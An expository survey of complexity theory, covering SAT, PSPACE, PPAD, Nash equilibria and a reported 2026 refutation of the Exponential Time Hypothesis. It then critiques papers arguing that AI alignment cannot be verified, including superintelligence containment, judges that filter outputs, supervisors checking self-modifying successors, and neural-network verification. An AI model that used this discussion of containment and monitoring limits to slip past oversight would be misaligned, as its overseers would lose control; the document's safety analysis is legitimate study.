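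A fast algorithm for bounded agreement would show that P = NP. Most researchers doubt that one exists, but nobody has proved that none does. Even if P ≠ NP, many individual cases are easy. The main practical method for satisfiability, conflict-driven clause learning, tries values for the variables until it reaches a contradiction, then adds a clause that rules out the combination that caused it. It often solves formulas with far more than 300 variables.

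A cap also changes which restrictions help. The equilibrium problem for the unbounded market was undecidable even if supply never fell and demand never rose as the price increased. With a cap, the same restriction makes the problem easy. If supply is below demand at the middle price, any equilibrium must be at a higher price. Otherwise, if there is an equilibrium, there is one at the middle price or below. Each test halves the range, so about 300 tests are enough instead of 2³⁰⁰.

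When the question is whether two circuits agree on every input, a single input on which they differ is short evidence for "no", but nobody knows a kind of short evidence that exists for every "yes". Let f again be the circuit for a formula, and let g always be 0. These circuits agree on every input exactly when the formula has no solution. The problem is therefore coNP-complete, where coNP is the class of questions whose "no" answers have short, quickly checkable evidence. Engineers face this problem whenever they check that a redesigned chip behaves exactly like the old one.

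### Systems with memory

The traffic junction had 540 states, few enough to list. A system with 300 bits of memory has 2³⁰⁰ states, though the circuit that computes its next state from the current one may need only a few thousand gates. The fixed-point problem for circuits is to decide whether such a system has an equilibrium, a state that the circuit leaves unchanged.

Deciding whether a finite system ever reaches an equilibrium from a given starting state may be harder than deciding whether it has one, because a record of the run can be too long to serve as evidence. For example, a 300-bit counter that starts at zero and adds 1 at every step takes 2³⁰⁰ − 1 steps to reach its highest value, where it stops.

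Answering the question takes little memory, however long it takes. A program can simulate the system while storing only its current state and a step count. If the system has not come to rest after 2³⁰⁰ steps, it must have repeated a state, so it will never come to rest. The problem is therefore in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

It is also PSPACE-complete. Any program with a polynomial limit on its memory is a system of this kind, since its memory is the state and a small circuit computes each step. We can change the program so that it comes to rest if its answer is "yes" and loops if the answer is "no". A fast way to decide whether such systems come to rest would then solve every problem in PSPACE quickly.

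PSPACE contains all of NP, because a program can try every possible piece of evidence in turn, reusing the same memory each time. Nobody has proved that PSPACE contains anything more, or even that any problem in it lies outside P.

### Finding a Nash equilibrium

Finding an equilibrium is easy in a zero-sum game. In the earlier heads-or-tails game, Row gets 3 for matching heads and 1 for matching tails. If Row chooses heads with probability q, Row expects 3q against heads and 1 − q against tails. Row can look for the largest v with v ≤ 3q and v ≤ 1 − q, which is 3/4 at q = 1/4. Column can solve a similar problem to limit the expected payment, and the result is also 3/4. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two values always match, so the two strategies form an equilibrium. Both calculations are linear programs, for which fast algorithms have existed since 1979.

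If one player's gain is not the other's loss, the players' calculations no longer separate like this. One can still search through every pair of sets of actions that the two players might use, but with 20 actions each there are about 10¹² pairs.

NP-completeness is the wrong measure of this difficulty. Deciding whether a game has an equilibrium is trivial, because Nash proved that the answer is always yes. The hard part is finding one, and there is good reason to think this is not as hard as 3-SAT. Suppose a fast reduction turned every formula into a two-player game, and any equilibrium of that game revealed either a solution to the formula or that none exists. For a formula without a solution, an equilibrium would then be a short, checkable proof that it has none. This would make NP and coNP the same class, which most researchers doubt.

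Small changes to the question make it much harder. Deciding whether a two-player game has a second equilibrium is NP-complete. *On Existence and Computational Complexity of Quasi-strict Equilibria* (2026) considers equilibria in which players use all of their best responses with positive probability. With three or more players, such an equilibrium may not exist, and deciding whether one does is exactly as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution.

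### Following a path to its other end

In 1994, Christos Papadimitriou defined PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution. Its central problem, End-of-Line, starts from a network of arrows between 2ⁿ points. Each point has at most one arrow leading in and at most one leading out, so the network consists of separate paths and loops. Point 0 is the start of a path. Every path has two ends, so there must be another end, and the task is to find one.

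With eight points, the arrows might be 0 → 5 → 3 → 6, a loop between 1 and 4, and 2 → 7. The points 6, 2 and 7 are all correct answers. For n = 300 there are too many arrows to list, so one circuit computes the next point and another the previous point. Following the path from 0 always leads to an end, but it may take about 2³⁰⁰ steps. No one knows whether a shortcut always exists. If the answer had to be the end of the path that starts at 0, the problem would be PSPACE-complete.

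PPAD contains every problem that has a fast reduction to End-of-Line. Finding an approximate market equilibrium is one such problem, because the walk through small triangles that finds it can be treated as a path in End-of-Line, with triangles as the points and doors as the arrows. Finding an equilibrium of a two-player game is in PPAD for a similar reason.

Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou found a reduction in the other direction. They first turn End-of-Line into the problem of finding a fixed point of a continuous map, then build a game whose players compute that map with their probabilities. Addition, for example, needs two extra players, W and Z. Let players X and Y choose 1 with probabilities 0.2 and 0.3, and otherwise 0. The payoffs are as follows:

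- W chooses A or B. With A, W gets 1 for each of X and Y who chooses 1. With B, W gets 1 if Z chooses 1.
- Z gets 1 for choosing 1 when W chooses A, or for choosing 0 when W chooses B.

Choosing A is worth 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 to W. If Z chose 1 with probability below 0.5, W would always choose A, and Z would do best to choose 1 every time, which is a contradiction. If the probability were above 0.5, W would always choose B, and Z would never choose 1, which is also a contradiction. So in every equilibrium, Z chooses 1 with probability exactly 0.5, the sum of the other two.

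Similar groups of players carry out the other operations, and a further step lets a few players act for all of them. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng reduced the number of players to two in 2006, so finding an equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete. With Shang-Hua Teng, they extended the result to approximate equilibria. *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* (2026) relies on the version for games with r actions per player, where an approximate equilibrium is one in which neither player can gain more than 1/r by switching.

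A fast algorithm for 3-SAT would also solve every problem in PPAD, but the reverse is not known. Some evidence that PPAD is hard comes from cryptography. *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (2026) cites several papers that derive this hardness from assumptions behind encryption. The paper itself studies maps on a grid in which raising an input never lowers an output. These maps always have a fixed point. On a line, as in the capped market, repeated halving finds one quickly, but according to the title, no polynomial-time algorithm exists for the general problem unless cryptographic assumptions fail.

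### How good an approximation is affordable

Suppose all payoffs lie between 0 and 1. A simple method finds strategies from which neither player can gain more than 1/2 by switching:

1. Pick any action i for Row, and let Column play a best reply j to it.
2. Find Row's best reply k to j, and let Row play i or k with probability 1/2 each.

Row plays the best reply half the time, and Column's action is the best reply to an action that Row plays half the time. The best guarantee from a fast algorithm is now about 0.31, according to *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026).

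For any fixed tolerance ε, an algorithm can find an approximate equilibrium in roughly n^(log n) steps in a game with n actions per player. Such games always have an approximate equilibrium in which each player picks at random from a list of about (log n)/ε² actions, so the algorithm can try all such lists. This is slower than polynomial time but much faster than trying 2ⁿ combinations. Whether a faster algorithm exists depends on hypotheses about running time, one of which is now known to be false.

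### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

P ≠ NP would imply only that 3-SAT has no polynomial-time algorithm. To get more precise lower bounds, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) in 1999. It states that for some fixed c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on formulas with n variables. In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted it. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary, human-led proof of 18 pages, according to Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

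*The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as 2 to the power of a constant times n log log n / √(log n), apart from a polynomial factor. The ratio of this exponent to n shrinks towards zero as n grows, though extremely slowly, so for every c > 0 the exponent eventually falls below cn.

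*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) illustrates one version of the method with the formula (x₁ or x₂) and (x₂ or x₃), which has five solutions. Both clauses contain x₂, so one cannot count their solutions separately. The method first writes the number of solutions as a sum of products, with 1 for true and 0 for false. It then replaces x₂ in the second clause with (1 − T)x₂ + Tx₃, where T is an adjustable number, and the sum becomes 5 − 2T.

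At T = 1, the second clause contains only x₃, and the formula splits into two independent parts with three solutions and one solution, so their product is 3. The sum changes at a rate of −2, so going back from T = 1 to T = 0 gives 3 + 2 = 5, the number of solutions of the original formula. In a large formula the curve is more complicated, and the algorithm needs the curve's value and rates of change at several points where the formula almost splits into small groups. The proof shows how to keep the total running time below 2^(cn) for every c > 0.

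None of this helps with formulas that people could write down. Dias and Lima calculate that if the unstated constant in the exponent were 3, the bound would beat exhaustive search only above about 10¹²⁶ variables. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, finds that the algorithm with the best bound tries every setting unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. Fortnow, in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning.

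Even in theory, the algorithm does little for bounded agreement. Turning a circuit into a 3-SAT formula adds a variable for every gate. A circuit with 300 inputs and 5,000 gates becomes a formula with about 5,300 variables, so a method that takes slightly fewer than 2⁵³⁰⁰ steps may still take more than 2³⁰⁰. Computational Complexity notes that, for the same reason, the algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem.

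P versus NP remains open. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved a related conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, which concerns circuits that add and multiply numbers. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that researchers have considered VP ≠ VNP a "warmup" to P ≠ NP since the late 1970s.

### Lower bounds that lose their premise

Many papers prove that if ETH is true, some problem has no algorithm faster than a stated bound. Those implications are still correct, but they no longer establish the bounds. For example, under ETH, the obvious way to find a clique (a group of points in a network that are all connected to each other) of k points among n, which takes about nᵏ steps, was essentially the best possible. Bounds that rest on the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis have also lost their premise, because that hypothesis implies ETH.

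Mark Braverman, Young Kun Ko and Omri Weinstein showed in 2015 that, if the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) holds, finding an approximate equilibrium whose total payoff is close to the highest of any equilibrium takes about n^(log n) steps.

Slightly weaker bounds may replace many of these. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt put forward in 1990. It is equivalent to the claim that, for every ε > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps. The new algorithms are consistent with this, because n log log n / √(log n) eventually exceeds n^(1−ε) for every ε > 0. Brunner and colleagues also prove a general rule for converting reductions from 3-SAT into lower bounds under the Satisfiability Hypothesis.

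Braverman, Ko and Weinstein turn a formula with n variables into a game with about 2^√n actions, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. For a game with N actions, the rule then still excludes algorithms that take N^((log N)^0.99) steps, almost the original bound. *Inapproximability of Euclidean Steiner Tree* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about whether the new premise is reasonable. An unrefuted hypothesis about 3-SAT also deserves less confidence than it did before October.

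The lower bound for finding an approximate equilibrium, no matter which one, rests on a different assumption, called ETH for PPAD. Aviad Rubinstein used it in 2016 to show that, for some fixed tolerance, two-player games require about n^(log n) steps. Deng and colleagues extend this to every fixed tolerance below 1, for games with enough players. *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* (2026) assumes that End-of-Line takes about 2^M steps, where M is the length of the circuits' description and the exponent may be smaller by logarithmic factors. Deng and colleagues point out that the new algorithms are consistent with this assumption because they reduce the exponent only by logarithmic factors.

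*Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (2026) states the hypothesis more strictly, with a lower bound of 2^(cM) steps for some fixed c > 0. This version is false if M counts the gates. One can write "this point is another end" as a 3-SAT formula whose number of variables is proportional to M, and the new algorithm then finds an end in fewer than 2^(cM) steps for every c > 0, once M is large enough. This matters little, because Rubinstein's bound follows from the looser version.

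Some bounds for approximate equilibria, such as those in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (2026), also relied on a second conjecture, PCP for PPAD. This conjecture is that, in games with many players who each interact with only a few others, finding strategies that are nearly best responses for most players is as hard as any problem in PPAD. Deng and colleagues note that an OpenAI paper has proved the conjecture, so those bounds now depend only on ETH for PPAD.

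### Bounds that need no hypothesis

The undecidability of the agreement problem does not depend on any hypothesis about running time. The proof assumes an algorithm that always gives the right answer, however slowly, and derives a contradiction, so neither a faster algorithm for 3-SAT nor a proof that P = NP would affect the result. If P = NP, a fast algorithm could decide for each n whether two circuits agree on some n-bit input. But settling a market without a price cap would still require knowing at which n to stop, and no algorithm can compute such a limit for every pair of programs.

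The argument behind the halting theorem also proves that some finite problems take a long time to solve. Suppose a fast tester T could decide, for any program of length n, whether it halts within 2ⁿ steps when run on its own text. Let C be the contrary program for T, built as in the halting proof. We can add comments to C's text until 2ⁿ is far larger than the time T needs. Now run C on its own text. If T answers "yes", C never halts, and if T answers "no", C halts well within the limit. T is wrong either way, so no such tester exists. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved a general theorem of this kind in 1965.

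In the market built from a program M, sellers offer a unit only if the price is at least the number of steps M takes to halt. With a price cap of 2ⁿ, this market has an equilibrium exactly when M halts within 2ⁿ steps. An algorithm can therefore decide for any M whether the capped market has an equilibrium, but no algorithm can do so in polynomial time, even if P = NP.

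## Arguments that AI alignment cannot be verified

An AI system is aligned if it behaves as people intend, or according to human values. AI systems are programs, so several authors have used the halting problem and Rice's theorem to argue that nobody can verify alignment. Their arguments depend on their assumptions about the system, the verifier and the meaning of "safe".

### Predicting harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, consider a superintelligence, a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than any human. It runs a program R on an input D, which describes the state of the world, and acts on the output. A controller should block R whenever running it on D would harm people, and allow it otherwise. This requires a harm tester that gives the right answer for every R and D. They prove that there is none:

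1. Given any program T and input I, write a new program that runs T on I and then carries out a harmful action.
2. Running T harms nobody by itself, so the new program does harm exactly when T halts on I.
3. A harm tester would therefore decide the halting problem, which is impossible.

"Superintelligence Cannot be Contained: Lessons from Computability Theory" applies the undecidability of the halting problem to a superintelligence. It assumes that the superintelligence can simulate a universal Turing machine and that its programming language includes at least one harmful action. It concludes that total containment is impossible in principle.

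The proof is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from these assumptions, because the proof also needs a machine that does harm as soon as an arbitrary computation ends. For example, a program could read the text of any other program, run it in isolation, and switch on a green lamp if it finishes. This program can carry out every computation, and no algorithm can predict for every input whether the lamp will come on. But anyone who reads its text can see that it does nothing except operate the lamp, even if its programming language has a harmful instruction that the program never uses.

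*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues that developers could build a very capable AI that does not run arbitrary programs, because the problems people want it to solve are not arbitrary. It also mentions that researchers have proved that an operating system was implemented correctly. An operating system runs whatever programs its users start, so a system's ability to run any program does not rule out proofs about the system itself.

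The result also depends on requiring the controller to allow every harmless program. Without that requirement, a controller could be perfectly safe by blocking everything. Alfonseca and colleagues write that in practice people will at best have to accept a small but positive error rate. But if a controller blocks every program it cannot certify as harmless, its errors can be limited to blocking harmless programs. The theorem does not determine how many useful programs it would have to block.

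They expect the reply that verification works for restricted classes of programs, and they mention its use in train scheduling. They answer that a superintelligence would be written in a Turing-complete language and take the state of the world as its input, because problems such as epidemics and climate change require this. But using a Turing-complete language does not make a program hard to verify. The lamp program needs such a language, but a program that adds 1 can be written in one too. The point about the input is stronger, because a proof that an AI will not harm people has to include assumptions about how the world responds to its actions, and those assumptions may be false. That difficulty would remain even if the halting problem were decidable.

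### Properties of functions and traits of machines

Alfonseca and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can decide whether a machine is superintelligent, because by Rice's theorem every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable. Fox (2024) objects in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that the traits people care about may not be semantic.

Fox calls any set of machines a trait. A trait that depends on more than the function a machine computes is syntactic, and Rice's theorem does not apply to it. Fox gives several reasons to think that the important traits are syntactic:

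- **Moral behaviour.** A self-driving bus with twenty schoolchildren on board has less than a second to avoid a cliff. A program that computes the right manoeuvre a minute later computes the same function as a fast one, but the bus goes over the edge.
- **Intelligence.** Few people would call a chatbot intelligent if it took a year to answer each question, however good its answers were.
- **Containment.** A machine might write a secret on its tape, erase it, and then compute exactly what a harmless machine computes. Its outputs are the same, but anyone watching the tape learns the secret.

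Fox concludes that Rice's theorem does not settle whether these traits are decidable, and that the question remains open until someone defines them precisely.

Fox is right about Rice's theorem, but a direct reduction can still prove a syntactic trait undecidable. Suppose that a machine counts as safe if it always responds within a set time, which may be longer for longer inputs, and never takes a harmful action. This trait is syntactic, because a slowed-down copy of a safe machine computes the same function and fails the test. Now take any program T and input I, and write the following program:

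- On input x, run T on I for as many steps as x has digits. If T has halted by then, take a harmful action. Otherwise, take a harmless one.

This program always responds quickly, and it does harm on some input if and only if T halts on I. Therefore, no algorithm can decide whether a machine has the trait. The proof that the agreement problem is undecidable uses the same construction.

Fox acknowledges that syntactic traits can be undecidable. One of the paper's theorems implies that adding finitely many machines to a non-trivial semantic trait never makes the trait decidable, because a program could store the additions in a table. A time limit makes safety decidable only if the question covers finitely many inputs.

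The distinction between a program's behavior and its text helps in choosing what to prove. Whether a program does no harm is undecidable, but a verifier can check that its text contains no instruction that operates anything except a particular lamp. If the lamp is safe, every program that passes this check is safe, so the verifier is sound. It is incomplete because it also rejects many safe programs.

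### Systems built from proved parts

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) begin with an impossibility result but reach a more hopeful conclusion. They assume there is a judge, a program that reads an input and an output and decides whether the output is acceptable. A system is aligned if its output is acceptable for every input. They note that, by Rice's theorem, no verifier can decide for every system whether it is aligned.

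The undecidability theorem is about arbitrary systems. Developers can instead start with a few components proved to be aligned and combine them only by operations proved to preserve alignment. This gives infinitely many systems that need no further check. Operations that preserve halting are easy to find. Each layer of a standard neural network performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and similar steps, so a network with finitely many layers always halts.

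Even if every call to a language model finishes, an agent can still call the model in an endless loop. Melo and colleagues would therefore add a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. They argue that guaranteed halting makes alignment decidable, because one can run the system on every possible input and apply the judge to each output.

This works only if the inputs have a fixed maximum length. The program that runs T for as many steps as x has digits always halts, but whether it ever does harm is still undecidable. Even with a fixed length, there are usually far too many inputs to check. A proof of safety also doesn't require halting, since a verifier can sometimes certify that a program that runs forever never reaches a harmful state.

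The other, more practical proposal is to run the judge on each output before releasing it. If the judge rejects the output, the system gives a default response that the judge accepts. This works for inputs of any length and for any model that always halts, so nobody has to verify the model. But it requires a judge that always halts and an acceptable default for every input.

The guarantee is only as good as the judge. Melo and colleagues give the example of a network that estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat. Adding a final step that limits the output to between 0 and 1 ensures a valid probability, but not an accurate one. A judge that examines one output at a time may also miss harm that several outputs cause together. For example, giving someone half of a password may be harmless on its own, but if someone else is given the other half, the two can combine them.

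### Sound, complete and fast

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) argues that no verifier can be sound, complete and fast at once. A sound verifier certifies only aligned systems, a complete one certifies every aligned system, and a fast one runs in polynomial time in the size of the system.

The argument has a computational part and a statistical part. The computational part relies on Rice's theorem for Turing-complete systems. For ordinary feedforward networks, in which data passes once through a fixed series of layers, it relies on the fact that checking even simple properties is NP-complete. Agarwal notes that deployed language models are not strictly Turing-complete, because they process a limited amount of text with limited numerical precision. The obstacle to verifying these models is therefore the amount of computation required, not undecidability.

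The statistical half of the argument relies on a fast verifier having time to test only finitely many inputs. Agarwal assumes that for any finite set of inputs, some aligned system and some misaligned system behave identically on all of them. A verifier is unsound if it certifies both systems and incomplete if it rejects both.

Agarwal illustrates this with a classifier that depends on a single number θ between 0 and 1. For any input x between 0 and 1, it outputs 1 if x is greater than θ, and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of the inputs, so θ must be at most 0.05. A classifier with θ = 0.04 is aligned and one with θ = 0.06 is not, but they differ only on inputs between 0.04 and 0.06. A verifier that tests 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 gets 1 from both classifiers on every input.

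But a verifier can read θ and compare it with 0.05. This method is sound, complete and fast, and needs no tests. Agarwal's proof assumes that the verifier only tests inputs, although the paper's definition gives the verifier the system itself.

Even a verifier restricted to testing could do much better in this example. At x = 0.05, the classifier outputs 1 if θ is below 0.05 and 0 otherwise, so this one test separates aligned from misaligned classifiers except when θ is exactly 0.05. Agarwal proves that n tests can leave a sound verifier unable to certify aligned classifiers over an interval of length at least 1/(2n + 2). However, the proof chooses the boundary between aligned and misaligned after the tests are fixed, whereas a verifier given the boundary in advance can test there.

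The statistical half therefore applies to testing from outside, where a customer can send questions to an AI system but cannot inspect it. It shows why good test results do not amount to a proof, but it does not limit a developer who can read the system's parameters.

This also affects Agarwal's claim that the two halves are independent, so that the statistical barrier would remain even if P = NP. If P = NP, a fast algorithm could use a feedforward network's parameters to decide any property for which the problem is in NP, without testing the network.

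Agarwal also reports an experiment in which a small network with two inputs and 32 hidden units learned to output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs were between 0.5 and 1. A fast, sound method that computes a lower limit on the output could certify this for 49% of that region, but not for 64% or more. Agarwal presents the result as confirming the theorem. However, the method uses the network's parameters, so it does not test the theorem's statistical half, and it failed on larger portions of the region because its estimates are loose. Each hidden unit switches on or off along a straight line. The 32 lines divide the square of possible inputs into at most 529 pieces, and the output is linear on each piece, so its lowest value is at a corner of some piece. A computer could check all the corners almost instantly.

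### Every finite machine at once

An exhaustive search can in principle settle questions about finite systems, including real computers. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) uses a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 to argue that AGI alignment still cannot be verified. AGI here means a system that can carry out any computation and modify itself without restriction.

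Trakhtenbrot's theorem is about finite structures, which are finite sets of objects with relations between them, such as towns connected by one-way roads. Statements about these structures use the relations, the words "and", "or" and "not", and the phrases "for every object" and "there is an object". For any single map of towns, one can check the statement "every town has a road leading out of it" by going through the towns. But Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can decide, for every statement of this kind, whether it is true in all finite structures.

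The proof treats the record of a halting computation as a finite structure. Its objects serve as moments in time and as squares of a Turing machine's tape. Its relations describe the machine's state at each moment, the position of its head and the symbol on each square. For any machine M, one can write a statement that the tape starts out correctly, every step follows M's table, and M reaches its halting state at some moment. This statement is true in some finite structure exactly when M halts. Its negation is true in all finite structures exactly when M never halts, so an algorithm that decided truth in all finite structures would solve the halting problem.

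The theorem rules out a single algorithm that settles every question of this kind for junctions of every size, but it does not prevent anyone from verifying a particular finite machine, such as the junction with two traffic lights. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that safety is decidable for any fixed finite structure, but argues that an AGI needs a universal guarantee because it might modify itself into any finite configuration.

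A system's ability to rewrite its own program does not make verification undecidable on a fixed computer. The program is stored in the computer's memory, so every version it could turn itself into is a state of the same finite machine. A search through all the states the machine can reach would therefore cover all these versions. This search is possible in principle, but it would take far too long to run.

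If the system can keep adding hardware, no finite search covers every case, but people can still prove facts about infinitely many sizes at once. For example, n² + n is even for every whole number n because it is the product of n and n + 1, one of which is even. Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out a method that finds such a proof whenever the statement is true, but not a proof for a particular design.

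### Systems that change themselves

Gumbau Mezquita describes self-modification as a computable rule that turns the text of each program into the text of its next version. If two programs compute the same function, their next versions must also compute the same function. The paper assumes that at least one safe program has an unsafe next version, and that a program that never outputs anything counts as unsafe and has an unsafe next version. Under these conditions, it proves that no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next version has the same status, safe or unsafe, as the original. Rice's theorem applies because keeping the same status is a non-trivial semantic property.

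The paper infers from this that no algorithm can decide whether a system known to be safe will still be safe after its next modification. This inference is mistaken, and the paper's own example is a counterexample. There, a program is safe if it halts on every input, and the modification rule turns each program into one that behaves as before on input 0 and runs forever on all others. Every modified program is therefore unsafe, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is always right. In this example, whether a program's status stays the same is undecidable only because it is undecidable whether the original program is safe.

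For other rules, the conclusion is true. Suppose a program is safe if it outputs 0 on input 0. Suppose also that, under the rule, the program's output on input 1 is the number of some other program, and the next version runs that other program and then outputs 0. A safe program can have any number as its output on input 1, so predicting whether its next version is safe requires solving the halting problem.

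The paper also claims that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can have a lasting certificate of safety. But suppose a medical pump is safe if it never delivers more than 5 millilitres an hour. A short, fixed program passes on the dose a larger program selects, but caps it at this limit. The larger program can rewrite itself as often as it likes, and the dose will never exceed the limit as long as it cannot alter the fixed program or the pump. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem does not apply if the permitted changes never make a safe system unsafe, but says this restriction sacrifices some capacity for self-improvement. In the pump example, the system loses only the ability to remove the limit.

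The paper also argues that having one AGI supervise another does not help. A supervisor able to judge everything an AGI might do would itself have to be an AGI and would need its own supervisor, and so on forever. This argument assumes that the supervisor has to work out for itself whether the other system is safe. If the supervised system has to supply a proof, the supervisor only has to check it, and a fixed program that never modifies itself can do that. The supervised system may fail to find a proof for a safe change, and it then has to do without that change.

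### Trusting a successor

A system that must prove each change safe faces a further problem if its successors must find their own proofs. Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving, from a fixed system of axioms S, that the action is safe. It is considering building a faster successor that follows the same rule. The agent cannot foresee everything the successor will do, but it might reason that the successor will take an action only if S proves the action safe, and that whatever S proves is true, so everything the successor does will be safe.

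Martin Löb's 1955 theorem shows that the agent cannot carry out this reasoning within S. The theorem applies to any system S that includes enough arithmetic and whose axioms an algorithm can list. For any sentence P, if S proves "if S proves P, then P", then S also proves P.

For the proof, suppose that S proves "if S proves P, then P". By a construction like the one in Kleene's recursion theorem, there is a sentence L that S proves equivalent to "if S proves L, then P". The argument then has three steps:

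1. If S proves L, then S also proves that it proves L, because a proof is a finite text that one can check by calculation. Combining this with L itself gives a proof of P in S.
2. So if S proves L, then S proves P, and by the starting assumption P follows. All this reasoning can take place within S, so S proves "if S proves L, then P".
3. That sentence is equivalent to L, so S proves L. By the first step, S proves P.

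If P is the sentence "0 = 1", the result is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, because a system that proved its own consistency would also prove that 0 = 1.

Let P be "action b is safe". The agent can prove "if S proves that b is safe, then b is safe" only if S already proves that b is safe. To approve the successor by this reasoning, the agent would need S to prove the safety of every action for which it relies on the successor's proofs. The agent could then no longer let the successor work out which actions are safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, who studied self-modifying AI, named this the Löbian obstacle in 2013.

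One workaround is to give the agent a stronger formal system than its successor. If the agent's axioms are S plus the assumption that whatever S proves is true, it can approve a successor that uses S. By the same method, that successor can approve only agents that use a system weaker than S. An agent that starts with ten layers of such assumptions can approve a chain of ten generations, each with one layer fewer than the last.

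The obstacle also disappears if the argument for safety does not rely on the successor's proofs. For example, one can prove from the text of the pump's fixed program that the dose never exceeds 5, whatever the larger program does. Löb's theorem also does not prevent people who already trust S from accepting the successor, because they believe that S proves only true statements and do not have to prove this within S.

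### A proof about one system

In the November paper *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) takes a more cautious position than Gumbau Mezquita. The paper's argument about verification relies on Agarwal and on older results about the difficulty of checking programs and networks, rather than on a new theorem. It also cites *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025), which argues that verifying safety is coNP-complete, a claim about how much computation verification takes, not whether it is computable. Großmann acknowledges that these are worst-case results and that some restricted systems may be verifiable, but considers worst-case results appropriate for anyone who wants general guarantees.

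"General" can describe a method that works for every system or a guarantee that covers one system in every situation. The undecidability theorems rule out only the first.

Großmann's other arguments do not depend on computability. People disagree about values and change their minds, so alignment may have no fixed target. Systems that are each aligned may also cause harm when they interact. If these arguments are right, a proof that one system meets a fixed specification would be less valuable, even if one exists.

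The usual reply to arguments from Rice's theorem is that developers need a proof about the system they are building, not about every possible program. CSER compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, but Pythagoras's theorem has a proof. Commenters on the forum post *Design, Implement and Verify* make the same point with calculators. No algorithm can recognise every program that adds two numbers, but an engineer building a calculator only has to find one program that can be shown to add them.

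The best answer to this reply is in the post itself. Its author agrees that Rice's theorem seems to prove too much, since it would appear to rule out all useful software. Programmers avoid the problem by developing a program together with an understanding of why it works. Training a large neural network, by contrast, adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network performs well on examples, and nothing in this process ensures that there is a proof of good behaviour short enough for anyone to find. The author concludes that trying to verify a complex, opaque system after it has been built is pointless, and that verification has to go along with design. Melo and colleagues similarly call for systems whose architecture guarantees alignment.

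This is a serious objection to the hope of training a system first and proving it safe later. But it is a claim about how training works, and it does not follow from Rice's theorem. As one commenter points out, large neural networks are not arbitrary programs, and a verifier can use their structure. A verifier may also output "I don't know", in which case developers can change the network or train another one. They need only one useful, certified system, so they can discard any network that the verifier fails to certify, even if it is safe.

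## What can be verified about neural networks and AI agents

What a verifier can establish about a neural network depends first on the network's design. A feedforward network takes inputs of a fixed size, recurrent networks and transformers can process inputs of any length, and an agent can call a network repeatedly. Verification becomes harder in roughly that order, and some questions about these systems are undecidable unless memory or precision is limited.

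### Feedforward networks

The most common unit in a feedforward network multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds them up. It outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Take a network with two inputs x and y, each between −1 and 1, and two such units:

a = max(0, x + y) and b = max(0, x − y)

The network's output is a + b, and suppose that any output above 2.5 would be dangerous. Nobody can test all the inputs, because there are infinitely many. But each unit is either on or off, which leaves four cases:

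- If both are on, the output is (x + y) + (x − y) = 2x, which is at most 2.
- If only a is on, the output is x + y, which is at most 2.
- If only b is on, the output is x − y, which is at most 2.
- If both are off, the output is 0.

The output therefore never exceeds 2. The same method works for every network of such units whose weights are fractions, because the output is a linear formula in each case and a linear program can find its highest value. So these questions are decidable, but a network with n units can have up to 2ⁿ cases.

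Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether some input violates a property of this kind is NP-complete. A translation from 3-SAT shows why it is hard. Each variable xᵢ becomes an input between 0 and 1. A clause such as (x₁ or not x₂ or x₃) becomes a unit that computes max(0, 1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃). When the inputs are all 0 or 1, the unit outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. To rule out inputs in between, the translation adds a term xᵢ − max(0, 2xᵢ − 1) for each variable, which is 0 at both ends and positive elsewhere. The sum of all these terms is never negative, and some input makes it 0 exactly when the formula has a solution.

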